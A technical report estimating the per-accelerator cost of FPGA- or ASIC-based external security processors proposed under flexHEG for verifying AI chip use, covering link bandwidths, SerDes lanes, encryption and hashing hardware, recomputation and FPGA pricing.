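# The cost per AI accelerator of external security processors built from FPGAs or ASICs

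## What is being priced, and how the cost is counted

An external security processor is a small computer that sits on the connections between an AI accelerator and the machines around it. An accelerator is the chip package that does the heavy arithmetic for AI, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Its instructions and data arrive over a few links: a host link to the CPU that manages it, a scale-out link through a network card to the rest of the cluster, and often a faster scale-up link to nearby accelerators. A security processor on one of these links can read the traffic, encrypt it, sign it so that the recipient can check its origin, or block it. Researchers have proposed using such devices to verify how companies and states use their AI chips, for instance under a treaty that limits the size of training runs. Nobody sells one for this purpose, so the cost it would add to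 each accelerator has to be estimated from the prices of similar parts and assumptions about the design.

### The device

Much of the thinking about external security processors comes from a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the accelerator and an auxiliary processor in the same tamper-detecting enclosure. It calls the auxiliary processor a "guarantee processor", while earlier flexHEG papers call it a "secure processor". Both terms refer to what this report calls the security processor.

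*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) outlines how a group of these devices would work together. Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each security processor looks up the public keys of the partners on its list, or asks an outside authority to approve them. It then generates a random session key and sends it, encrypted, to the approved partners. During the job, it decrypts incoming data and encrypts everything its accelerator sends, using AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects alteration. An accelerator not on the list receives only unreadable data. Because its accelerator's traffic passes through it, each processor can also attach a running tally of computation to the results it passes on, so that a finished model comes with a verifiable total.

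The cost depends a good deal on whether traffic has to go through the device. Petrie and Aarne call a component placed directly on the data path an "interlock". An interlock can stop traffic, but it must also handle all of it at line rate, the full speed of the link, or the accelerator has to wait. A tap only copies traffic for inspection. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, separates passive taps, which split off some of the light in an optical fibre and cannot alter or stop anything, from active taps, which receive the signal and send it out again. An active tap's hardware requirements are close to an interlock's, whereas sampling the traffic can be enough for a passive tap.

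The flexHEG papers give two main reasons for building a separate chip, even though the accelerator already contains processors that could do some of this work. First, a dedicated processor is easier to audit, because it can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing an accelerator maker's trade secrets. Second, an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the scheme still works if the inspecting party does not trust the accelerator's inner workings. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same proposal, adds that a separate chip disrupts the accelerator's design process less and can serve several accelerator types. The report also concedes a serious weakness: anyone who intercepts accelerators in the supply chain before the security processor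 is attached obtains unrestricted chips, unless each accelerator is cryptographically paired with one particular processor and cannot run without it.

The argument that a separate security processor is easy to audit depends on the processor being modest and not needing to be fast. But an interlock on a fast link does need to be fast, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, and it may need an upgrade whenever the link gets faster. Unlike data that stays within one chip, data that passes through a second chip needs SerDes lanes, each a high-speed serial transmitter and receiver, both to enter that chip and to leave it. The number of lanes drives the chip's size and power, and so much of its cost.

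### FPGA or ASIC, unit cost or one-time cost

An external security processor could use either an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), whose logic the owner can reconfigure after manufacture, or an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), whose fixed logic is designed for one purpose. According to Jon Peddie Research's *FPGA AI Chip Market to Surpass $100M Shipments by 2031* (2026), FPGAs typically go into test chips and low-volume devices, where the time and cost of an ASIC aren't justified. Cankaya considers either suitable for taps, because parsing and fingerprinting traffic is mathematically simple but must be done very fast.

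Security is another reason to choose FPGAs. Outsiders can audit the configuration that an FPGA loads, and the chip's regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to find. Operators can also load different configurations with equivalent logic, which makes many hidden hardware changes impractical to exploit. A buyer might therefore choose an FPGA even at volumes where an ASIC would be cheaper.

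*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an early version of a similar device, a prototype in which a Xilinx FPGA board acted as "security controller" for a host CPU and four GPUs. All of them shared a switch for PCIe, the usual connection between a CPU and its add-in cards. The board's programmable logic ran at 100 MHz. This setup is much less demanding than a full-speed interlock on every GPU's own link, so the prototype supports the idea of an external security processor but is little help in estimating its price.

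An FPGA design has a higher bill of materials (BOM) but a lower one-time engineering cost than an ASIC design. The BOM is the cost of all purchased parts in one finished unit, and it recurs with every unit. One-time engineering cost, often abbreviated NRE for "non-recurring engineering", covers design, verification, manufacturing masks and testing, and the developer pays it once regardless of how many units are made.

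Engineering can cost far more than parts when only one device is built. In a related project, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The expected cost of a demonstration device is about that of a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small bill of materials. Parts may become the largest cost in a production run of a hundred thousand, so a price per accelerator has to include both engineering and parts.

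### The formula

The cost per accelerator is the sum of three terms:

Cost per accelerator = (U × R ÷ A) + (N ÷ T) + P

The table defines the symbols and gives each an invented, round value for a small example. None of the values is an estimate for a real device.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| U | Unit cost: the BOM of one security processor, plus assembly and testing | $2,000 |
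| R | Redundant copies: how many processors do the same job side by side | 3 |
| A | Accelerators served by one such group of processors | 4 |
| N | One-time engineering cost of the whole programme | $20 million |
| T | Total accelerators covered, over all units ever built | 100,000 |
| P | Lifetime power cost per accelerator, including the removal of heat | $120 |

The first term is $2,000 × 3 ÷ 4, or $1,500. The second is $20 million ÷ 100,000, or $200. For the third, suppose each processor draws 40 watts. Three processors shared among four accelerators then draw 30 watts per accelerator. Over 40,000 hours, or roughly four and a half years, that is 1,200 kilowatt-hours, which costs $120 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, including cooling. The total is $1,820 per accelerator, without discounting future electricity bills.

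R is included because a processor that everyone trusts is hard to find. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying security processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the outputs. With three processors, a two-thirds vote can overrule one that misbehaves. They also note that a compromised processor in the group might be used to sabotage the accelerator. The 2024 interim report lists three redundant FPGAs with voting as an open design question. Multiplying the whole unit cost by three may overstate the total, because the copies might share a board or a power supply.

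A is the number of accelerators behind one device or one voting group, while T is the number in the whole programme. The flexHEG overview of 2025 allows for several accelerators under a single processor. In the invented example, engineering would cost $20,000 per accelerator if the programme covered only 1,000 accelerators. With T back at 100,000, the total cost per accelerator would be $6,680 if each had its own group of three processors, or $740 if four accelerators shared a single processor without redundant copies. Increasing A can also increase U, because a device that serves four accelerators may have to carry four times the traffic.

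Double counting is another source of error. The price of a finished FPGA already includes its maker's design costs and profit, so those belong in U. The buyer of a custom ASIC pays for the design directly, so design costs go into N.

### What proponents have said about cost

One constraint stated in the 2024 interim report is that the cost of GPUs should not rise significantly. Petrie and colleagues judged that manufacturers could likely make the secure processor at low cost relative to the accelerator, but they gave no itemised estimate and specified no chip, lane count or board. They also left open what hardware full encryption of the links would need, and how much board space and power it would take.

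They did describe a prototype, then under development from off-the-shelf components, at less than $5,000 per unit. Most of that was for the AI processor, so everything else must have come to less than $2,500. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of securing a frontier accelerator, because an AI processor that costs under $5,000 is far less powerful and would not need guarding at anything like frontier link speeds. The prototype was also not meant to meet the proposal's full security requirements, but to give other researchers something to improve on.

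The interim report's closest equivalent to a cost calculation is an estimate of the computation needed for encryption. It assumes an Nvidia H100 accelerator with 900 gigabytes per second of scale-up traffic and 60 operations to encrypt each byte, which gives 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, just under 3% of the chip's capacity. Petrie and Aarne repeated the calculation in 2025 with 75 operations per byte, including authentication, and also got about 3%. These estimates give a useful order of magnitude for the work involved, but they are a poor guide to the price of an external device because they measure the load in units of the accelerator's own arithmetic and leave out the SerDes lanes, board and packaging that a second chip requires.

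By 2025, Petrie and Aarne had offered a rough guess at how much extra cost would be a significant burden for AI developers: 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if there is high-level buy-in. These are guesses about what buyers would tolerate, not estimates of what the device costs, so they are not evidence that it is cheap.

These percentages are also easy to apply to the wrong base. The design goal behind them is that flexHEG hardware should not significantly increase "the total datacenter cost". That total includes buildings, networking, power equipment and servers as well as the accelerators, so a given percentage of it is more money than the same percentage of the chip price. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accelerator costs $30,000 and its share of the complete data centre is $50,000. The 5% threshold is then $2,500 on the data-centre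 basis and $1,500 on the chip basis, so the $1,820 device from the example meets it only on the data-centre basis. The interim report framed its goal around the cost of GPUs, so the two flexHEG documents use different bases.

The percentages apply to flexHEG hardware as a whole, so the security processor and the enclosure must together fit within them. Power consumption is a separate goal on the same list, so the percentages probably exclude the electricity that the formula counts under P.

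Cankaya sets a stricter target for network taps, under 5% and ideally under 1%, and measures it against a third base, the "monitored compute". The same research note puts the hardware for a passive tap, including optics, below $10,000 a unit. That would be expensive for a tap that watched a single accelerator. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre, where a few links carry the entire site's traffic, would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the facility, and that taps on the optical links inside it would cost roughly 0.2–1.5%. These low figures are credible for shared links and for sampling, but they do not apply to an interlock that must handle every byte of one accelerator's traffic.

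### What the count leaves out

The formula covers the cost of the processor but not of the tamper-protected enclosure around it. That is a large omission, since without physical protection an attacker could wire around the device. The original flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists intrusion-sensing meshes, radio-based detection, a mechanism that permanently disables the chip, and batteries to keep these running when mains power is off. The enclosure must also let the accelerator's heat escape. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues saw no major reason to expect a high cost per unit, but said it would depend on the design, which is still undecided.

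The cost per accelerator also excludes inspections. The 2025 flexHEG overview says early versions of the technology will probably need occasional physical inspections in practice, and inspectors need a register of who owns each device and where it is. The salaries and travel this requires depend more on the treaty or regulation than on the chip.

The third omission, lost accelerator performance, could be the most expensive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guarantee processor. Without measurements, the formula cannot include this loss. However, a data centre that runs 1% slower gets 1% less work out of everything its owner has paid for, which is at least half of the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable in ordinary circumstances.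 Failures add to this, because an interlock that breaks down cuts off whatever is behind it. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a language model might earn $100,000 a day, so a one-day outage would cost about $390 per accelerator.

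## How the guarded link sets the size of the device

The unit cost of a security processor depends mostly on which link it guards. A network link from a few years ago runs at 400 Gb/s each way, while the scale-up link of Nvidia's Rubin accelerator runs at 14,400 Gb/s each way, 36 times as fast. A chip that keeps up with the network link resembles an ordinary network card, but one that keeps up with the scale-up link is closer to a data-centre switch.

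### Bandwidth per accelerator

Published bandwidths are easy to misread by a factor of two. Network equipment makers usually quote gigabits per second in one direction. Figures for PCIe and for NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, are usually in gigabytes per second and add both directions together. Nvidia lists 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU for its Hopper generation (including the H100), 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell and 3,600 GB/s for Rubin, and describes the link as bidirectional.

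Petrie and Aarne give the bandwidth of the H100's host link as 128 GB/s, counting both directions. A PCIe 5 lane runs at 32 Gb/s, so a link of 16 lanes ("x16") carries 512 Gb/s, or 64 GB/s, each way. PCIe 6 doubles the speed of each lane, which brings the total for both directions to 256 GB/s. That figure fits Nvidia's statement that Rubin's NVLink has over 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe 6.

Even a single row of a datasheet can count bandwidth in one direction for one system and in both directions for another. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet for the Vera Rubin platform lists a scale-out bandwidth of 28.8 TB/s for the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, which is 3,200 Gb/s per GPU. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives the network bandwidth as 1,600 Gb/s per GPU, so the rack figure must count both directions. The same row lists 0.4 TB/s for the four-GPU NVL4, which is 800 Gb/s per GPU. That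 matches the network bandwidth in the datasheet's notes, so this figure counts one direction. Anyone who sized a device by reading the NVL72 figure as one direction could buy twice the hardware the link requires.

The quoted bandwidths in the table are published figures, except for the PCIe 6 value, which is inferred as above. The last three columns are calculated without accounting for the small share of each link used for signalling overhead.

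| Link | Quoted bandwidth | Directions counted | One way | Lanes per side | Lanes for an inline device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host, PCIe 5 x16 | 128 GB/s | Both | 512 Gb/s | 16 at 32 Gb/s | 32 |
| Host, PCIe 6 x16 | 256 GB/s | Both | 1,024 Gb/s | 16 at 64 Gb/s | 32 |
| Scale-out, 400 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | One | 400 Gb/s | 4 at 100 Gb/s | 8 |
| Scale-out, 800 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | One | 800 Gb/s | 4 at 200 Gb/s | 8 |
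| Scale-out, 1,600 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | One | 1,600 Gb/s | 8 at 200 Gb/s | 16 |
| Scale-up, Hopper NVLink | 900 GB/s | Both | 3,600 Gb/s | 36 at 100 Gb/s | 72 |
| Scale-up, Blackwell NVLink | 1,800 GB/s | Both | 7,200 Gb/s | 36 at 200 Gb/s | 72 |
| Scale-up, Rubin NVLink | 3,600 GB/s | Both | 14,400 Gb/s | 36 at 400 Gb/s, or 72 at 200 Gb/s | 72 or 144 |

The scale-out link's bandwidth is also growing quickly. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), it doubles from 800 Gb/s per GPU in the GB300, a late Blackwell system, to 1,600 Gb/s in Rubin. The number of network cards in a rack also doubles, from 72 to 144, so each card still carries 800 Gb/s. A security processor that guards one card rather than one GPU would therefore not need to be faster.

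The PCIe rows don't apply to every accelerator. In Nvidia's rack-scale systems, the CPU connects to its GPUs over NVLink-C2C instead. According to Nvidia's documentation, this link carries 900 GB/s between one CPU and two Blackwell GPUs in the GB200, about seven times as much as a PCIe 5 x16 link. The Rubin version carries 1.8 TB/s. The three chips share a circuit board, with no slot or cable where a third party could insert a device. A security processor for these systems would more plausibly sit beyond the CPU and guard the CPU and its GPUs as one unit. Servers that pair a GPU board with separate x86 CPUs still use PCIe as the host link.

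### From bandwidth to lanes

A SerDes lane sends and receives at the same time, so the number of lanes needed on each side of a device is the one-way bandwidth divided by the speed of a lane. For a PCIe 5 x16 host link, this is 512 Gb/s ÷ 32 Gb/s, or 16 lanes. An inline device needs 16 lanes towards the CPU and 16 towards the accelerator, 32 in all.

Blackwell's NVLink carries 1,800 GB/s in total, which is 900 GB/s, or 7,200 Gb/s, in each direction. The GPU spreads this over 18 links, so each link carries 400 Gb/s each way and needs two lanes at 200 Gb/s. The device therefore needs 36 lanes towards the accelerator and 36 towards the switch, or 72 in all.

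The NVLink device has only 2.25 times as many lanes as the PCIe device but 14 times the bandwidth, because each lane runs more than six times as fast. Faster lanes take more chip area and power and tolerate less signal loss in the board, so the price per lane of a PCIe part is a poor guide to that of an NVLink part.

The 72 Blackwell GPUs in an NVL72 rack have 2,592 NVLink lanes, and the rack's switches have the same number to connect to them. Inline security processors on every GPU would need 5,184 lanes, twice as many as the switches, because they connect to the GPUs on one side and the switches on the other. They would therefore be substantial hardware, whatever logic they contained.

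Rubin doubles the bandwidth again. SemiAnalysis describes its NVLink as 36 custom "400G" SerDes links. An outside designer with only 200 Gb/s lanes would need 72 on each side, or 144 in all. NVLink is also proprietary. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets partners connect semi-custom chips to it, but it is unclear whether Nvidia would support a device meant to police its own GPUs.

The scale-out link is far less demanding. Sun lists eight of Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network cards, with 200 Gb/s lanes, in a tray of four Rubin GPUs. A separate device behind each card would need four lanes on each side. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design avoids these extra lanes by modifying or replacing the network card itself. The card already has PCIe lanes on one side and network lanes on the other, so the security function adds logic and memory but no extra ports.

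### Forwarding, filtering and hashing

The lanes set the device's minimum cost, and its functions determine any cost above that. The simplest function is forwarding, in which the device recovers the incoming bits, cleans up the signal and sends it on. Forwarding needs almost no memory, and the device doesn't need to interpret the bits. Its only means of control is to cut the link.

To block some traffic and let the rest through, the device has to parse each packet's header, which gives its source and destination. The work depends more on the number of packets than on the number of bytes. At 800 Gb/s, about 24 million packets of 4,096 bytes arrive each second, which a chip running at a billion cycles a second can easily handle. The smallest Ethernet packets could arrive 1.2 billion times a second, more than one per cycle. Because an attacker can choose the packet size, a line-rate filter has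 to be built for the smallest packets, even if ordinary AI traffic uses large ones.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and computing it requires processing every byte. An auditor can later compare the hash of the traffic with the hash of whatever the operator declares was sent. SHA-256, a common choice, takes 64 rounds of computation for each 64-byte block, so a circuit that does one round per cycle at 1 GHz hashes 8 Gb/s. Keeping up with one direction of an 800 Gb/s link would take about 100 such circuits. Each would work on a different packet or stream, because hashing a block requires the result of the previous one.

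*SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting memory chips, gives the area of a SHA-256 circuit as 0.0625 mm² in a long-outdated 45-nanometre manufacturing process. A hundred of them would take about 6 mm². The AES engine in the same paper takes 0.15 mm² for 53 Gb/s, so 800 Gb/s of encryption would fit in less than 3 mm². The comparison assumes that the hash circuit does one round per cycle, but it is enough to show that hashing everything doesn't necessarily take less chip area than encrypting everything.

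### Encryption

AES-GCM suits fast links because separate engines can process different parts of the data at the same time. Each engine encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of unpredictable bits, then combines that stream with the data bit by bit. It can prepare the stream before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. Secure-IC's *1.5Tb MACsec Engine*, a design that chip makers can license, adds no clock cycles for encryption. A second calculation produces a tag that reveals any alteration and can be sent after the data. The same counter values must never be used twice with the same key.

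Petrie and Aarne's 75 operations per byte come from the structure of the method. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, or roughly 50 per byte, and authentication adds half as much again. Set against the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, that yields their 3% for NVLink, along with figures for memory and PCIe:

- NVLink: 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%
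- Memory: 3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11.4%
- PCIe: 128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 0.5%

The 2025 report repeats the memory bandwidth in its PCIe line, which would give 11% again. The stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s, so the repeated bandwidth looks like a copying error rather than a mistake in the estimate. The memory line doesn't matter for an external device, because memory traffic never leaves the accelerator's package.

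The paper describes these percentages as shares of "computing power / energy / board space", but its method doesn't justify that description. The H100's 8-bit capacity comes from circuits that multiply and add matrices, which can't do the substitutions, shuffles and bitwise operations that make up most of AES. Encrypting traffic in software would probably take more than 3% of a GPU's capacity. A circuit wired for AES needs far less than 3% of the chip, because it completes whole rounds in a single cycle without fetching instructions.

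The proxy can fail badly, as it does for Rubin. Nvidia cut back 8-bit integer arithmetic on that chip in favour of other number formats, and the datasheet lists only 250 trillion such operations per second. By the same formula, encrypting Rubin's 3.6 TB/s of NVLink traffic would take 108% of the GPU, yet the datasheet also advertises a protected environment that spans the whole rack, including the NVLink fabric.

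Figures for dedicated engines are much more useful. CAST's *AES-GCM Authenticated Encrypt/Decrypt Engine* is another licensable design, and its largest version needs 496,217 gates to process 435.2 Gb/s in a 7-nanometre process. Guarding Blackwell's NVLink means encrypting 7,200 Gb/s and decrypting another 7,200, which would take 34 of these engines. Together they would have about 17 million gates, or 67 million transistors at the usual four per gate. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors (Nvidia, 2024), so the engines would add the equivalent of about 0.03% of its transistors, a hundredth of the 3% estimate. CAST's figures were calculated before physical layout and leave out the logic that spreads packets over 34 engines and keeps track of keys. Even if layout and this logic tripled the total, encryption would still need only about 0.1% as many transistors as the accelerator has.

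Older figures imply larger areas, and they disagree with each other. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) reports that an AES engine averages about 8 GB/s (64 Gb/s) and takes over 1 mm² and hundreds of milliwatts or more. For Blackwell's NVLink, that implies roughly 225 mm², compared with 41 mm² from the figures in *SecDDR*. The CAST design would take something like 1 mm² at typical 7-nanometre densities, so the age of the manufacturing process matters a great deal.

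Power is harder to estimate. *SecDDR* estimates 89 milliwatts for the three AES engines of a memory chip that transfers 35.2 Gb/s. Scaling that figure in proportion to bandwidth gives about 2.6 watts for both directions of a PCIe 5 x16 link and 37 watts for Blackwell's NVLink. A modern manufacturing process should reduce both considerably.

Encrypting a link without slowing it much requires enough encryption engines. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found AES hardware in the H100's copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory. This hardware protects traffic over PCIe, but the H100 leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for performance reasons. Blackwell does encrypt NVLink, but its encrypted PCIe transfers are slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured them at about 10 GB/s, less than a sixth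 of what a PCIe 5 x16 link can carry in one direction. The limit is software on the host CPU, where a single core reaches at most 13.9 GB/s.

An external device would need enough engines to avoid that limit. Petrie and Aarne ask for AES-GCM hardware that runs at 800 or 1,600 Gb/s, or has a clear path to those speeds, which match the scale-out link. Licensable designs already reach them in ASICs. Secure-IC's *AES-GCM Multi-Booster* offers up to 2,000 Gb/s in an ASIC but only 100 Gb/s in an FPGA. AMD's *400G High-Speed Crypto Engine* (2026) avoids much of that slowdown by using fixed AES-GCM circuits inside the FPGA.

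If a GPU encrypts its NVLink or PCIe traffic for the chip at the other end, a security processor between them can count and block packets but can't read their contents. To make the contents readable, either the operator must turn off the GPU's built-in encryption inside the tamper-protected enclosure, or the security processor must hold keys for both sides, decrypt each byte and encrypt it again. The second option doubles the number of cryptographic engines, which adds little to the price of the chip. But it also requires the accelerator maker to cooperate over keys, which an external device was partly meant to avoid.

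Encrypting the links would also affect network switches. Nvidia's NVLink switches add up results from several GPUs as the data passes through, which according to the datasheet cuts congestion in such operations by up to 50%. They couldn't do this with data they can't decrypt. Petrie and Aarne propose making the switches flexHEG nodes as well, with their own keys, so that they can decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result. The system would then need more guarded devices than the number of accelerators suggests.

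### Buffering and recomputation

The amount of memory the device needs depends on how long it has to hold the traffic. On an 800 Gb/s link, a microsecond of traffic in one direction is 100 kilobytes, which fits easily on a chip. A millisecond of traffic is 100 megabytes, which in most designs requires separate memory chips. Blackwell's NVLink delivers data nine times as fast, so holding it for the same time takes nine times as much memory.

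Some flexHEG functions require the device to hold data for a long time. To stop an operator from secretly combining separate simultaneous workloads, Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying data from outside the cluster, perhaps by a few seconds. Three seconds of a full 800 Gb/s link is 300 gigabytes. This is an upper limit, because outside data should be a small part of the total, but a device built to handle it would need as much memory as a server. Their method for counting computation also requires memory, because the interlock may have to hold incoming data until an outgoing transfer finishes, so that late arrivals can't influence results whose tally it has already sent. The tally itself is small, about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

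They also want enough permanent storage for months of logs. They assume that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels (small GPU programs) per second and that each kernel takes one kilobyte to describe, which comes to 78 gigabytes over three months. The rate looks low, since many kernels finish in well under a millisecond. At 1,000 kernels per second, the log would be 7.8 terabytes unless the device summarised it along the way.

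Recomputation is the most demanding function on the list. The device takes the inputs of a calculation reported by the accelerator, repeats a random part of it and compares the results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 repeated computing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and Petrie and Aarne say it would be useful to be able to double-check one of them. That requires roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power, though they say less could be workable.

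That small fraction is still large in absolute terms, because Blackwell is a very large chip. Aubrey lists 10,000 trillion operations per second for Blackwell in a 4-bit format, so the device would need 52 trillion. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Blackwell manages 80 trillion and the device would need 0.4 trillion. The same share of Blackwell's transistors is 1.1 billion, about 16 times as many as in the AES-GCM engines for all of its NVLink. The same share of its 1,200 watts is about 6 watts. These figures assume that the security processor is as efficient as Blackwell, but a simple, auditable chip made in an older process would be less efficient.

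The data also has to reach the device. Blackwell's memory delivers 8 TB/s, and 1/192 of that is 42 GB/s. Reading that much from the accelerator's memory over a PCIe 5 x16 link would use two-thirds of the link's capacity in one direction. A cheaper design would recompute fewer samples, or choose calculations that need little data relative to the amount of arithmetic.

The device could be built with less computing power, because the fraction of operations it checks affects how soon it detects cheating more than whether it does. If it checks each operation with a probability of 1 in 192, an operator who falsifies 133 operations has an even chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 1,000 escapes about once in 200 attempts. With a tenth of the computing power, an operator would have to falsify about 1,330 operations to face an even chance of being caught. That delay may be acceptable for a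 training run made up of many millions of operations, but not if a few false results were enough to hide something important.

A device that only filters and encrypts needs almost none of this. It needs a small control processor to manage keys and rules, but no matrix arithmetic, no access to the accelerator's memory and much less storage. New accelerator designs also affect it less. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors and performs up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so each multiprocessor does more than four times the work of one on Blackwell. A security processor sized to check the work of one Blackwell multiprocessor could check less than a quarter of the work of one on Rubin, even if the link it guarded had not changed.

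## The FPGA route: chip prices, capacity and power

Cankaya estimates that a mid-range FPGA, at about $4,000 in volume, can parse and hash 400 Gb/s of network traffic with less than a quarter of its logic. If so, engineers could start building a security processor for a scale-out link with parts already on the market. The estimate is reliable for the chip's logic but less so for its ports, and a single FPGA's ports can't handle the fastest links.

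### What a modern FPGA contains

An FPGA's programmable logic consists of lookup tables (LUTs), tiny memories that can each reproduce any function of a few input bits, and programmable wiring between them. *Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone, Putnam and colleagues, 2018) estimates that this flexibility makes the logic 10 to 20 times as large as the same circuit in an ASIC. But a network device consists mostly of memory, SerDes lanes and the controllers that drive them, which FPGA makers build as fixed circuits, much as an ASIC designer would. The Microsoft team therefore expected an FPGA for their network card to be only two or three times as large as an equivalent ASIC.

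An FPGA suits a security processor best when its fixed circuits can handle most of the processing. Those circuits can handle forwarding, and some FPGAs also have built-in AES-GCM engines for encryption. Parsing and hashing need programmable logic.

The table compares three current parts, using the manufacturers' maximum specifications. Actual numbers vary with the model and the package.

| | AMD Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P | Altera Agilex 7 I-Series | AMD Versal Premium VP1802 |
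|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Mid-range | High-end | Among the largest |
| Fastest lanes | 32 at up to 32.75 Gb/s | 4 at up to 116 Gb/s on each F-tile, a small transceiver chip in the package | 70 at up to 112 Gb/s |
| Built-in PCIe controller | PCIe 3 x16 or PCIe 4 x8 | PCIe 5 x16 | PCIe 5 x8 |
| Built-in AES-GCM | None | In some models | About 1,600 Gb/s |

The VP1802 has more than six times as many LUTs as the KU15P, and should cost several times as much.

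An FPGA's power draw depends as much on its configuration as on the chip, so a "typical" figure for a bare FPGA is of little use. Firestone and colleagues measured a complete board in working servers, which drew 17–19 watts on a 40 Gb/s network, depending on traffic. At 18 watts, the electricity costs $72, using the earlier example's 40,000 hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if we assume that a 400 Gb/s board draws 100 watts, the electricity would cost $400, a tenth of the KU15P's estimated price. Fitting the board into a server is a bigger problem than the electricity cost, since a typical PCIe slot allows 25 watts.

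### Three prices for the same chip

Distributors publish list prices for single chips, while large buyers negotiate lower prices in private. Manufacturers also sell finished cards and evaluation kits, which include a board, memory and connectors. These prices can differ widely. A kit can cost less than the list price of the chip on it, because manufacturers use kits to attract designers. For a production run, the unit cost should include the negotiated chip price and the cost of the board.

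Microsoft kept its negotiated prices secret, but Firestone and colleagues explain what determines them. At Microsoft's volumes, the maker can spread its engineering costs over so many chips that the price depends mostly on the silicon's area and the share of chips that work, which is usually high for FPGAs because of their regular structure. A buyer of a few thousand chips would pay much more per chip towards the maker's engineering and profit.

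Cankaya gives the KU15P's price as "~$4,000 or lower at volume", without naming a supplier or an order size. To calculate costs, Cankaya uses a more cautious $5,000 per FPGA, plus $450 per optical transceiver. Guarding 60 Tb/s of traffic at the edge of a very large data centre would, by Cankaya's estimate, take about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers, costing $885,000 in total. That is $5,900 for each FPGA and its two transceivers, excluding the board, power supply and assembly.

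A price of $4,000 is therefore plausible for planning, but little evidence supports it. A small programme could pay considerably more, and a buyer on Microsoft's scale would probably pay less.

### How much a KU15P can do

Cankaya's estimate starts from a published circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function. One copy of the circuit handles about 34 Gb/s and uses about 5,500 LUTs, so twelve copies handle 410 Gb/s and use 66,000 LUTs, or 13% of the KU15P's 522,720. Parsing packet headers adds another 5–10%, for a total under 25%. The hash figures come from an older FPGA family, so a KU15P might do somewhat better.

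However, a 400 Gb/s link carries 400 Gb/s in each direction, and twelve hash circuits can keep up with only one direction. Hashing both directions takes 24 circuits, which together with parsing use roughly 35–45% of the chip.

An operator could increase the load further by sending very small packets. SHA-3 with a 256-bit output processes 136 bytes per step, and a packet with less data still takes a whole step. At 400 Gb/s, about 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets can arrive each second, while one circuit completes about 31 million steps. Hashing each packet separately would take about 19 circuits per direction instead of 12, raising the total to 50–60% of the chip. Hashing several packets together would avoid most of this increase.

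A working product also needs logic around the security function. *FlexDriver*, by Eran, Fudim and colleagues, compares the size of several FPGA network designs, all on AMD chips of the KU15P's generation or the one before. Corundum, a complete network card, uses 62,400 LUTs at 100 Gb/s, which would be 12% of a KU15P. StRoM, which also runs a network transport protocol in hardware, uses 122,000, or 23%. The support logic of Nvidia's Innova-1, a card with an FPGA between the network chip and the cable, uses 169,000 LUTs at only 40 Gb/s, or 32%. A security processor could leave most of these tasks to the existing network card, but taking on any of them would quickly reduce the three-quarters of the chip that is spare.

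The same part has no built-in AES engine, so encrypting the link as well would require programmable logic. AES repeatedly replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, and one such table takes 32 six-input LUTs. A circuit that accepts a new 16-byte block every cycle needs 16 tables for each of AES-256's 14 rounds, or about 7,200 LUTs. At 350 MHz, a reasonable speed for an FPGA, it encrypts about 45 Gb/s. Keeping up with the link takes nine circuits for one direction or 18 for both, and the tables in all 18 take up about 25% of the chip. The rest of AES and the authentication step could plausibly raise that to 50–75%.

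By this estimate, a KU15P could hash a 400 Gb/s link in both directions or encrypt it in both directions, but probably not both. FPGA designs also become hard to wire up at full speed well before they use every LUT. Decrypting traffic with one key and encrypting it again with another could by itself exceed the chip's capacity. Secure-IC's licensable AES-GCM design, which reaches 100 Gb/s in an FPGA, also suggests that encryption at these speeds would use much of a mid-range part.

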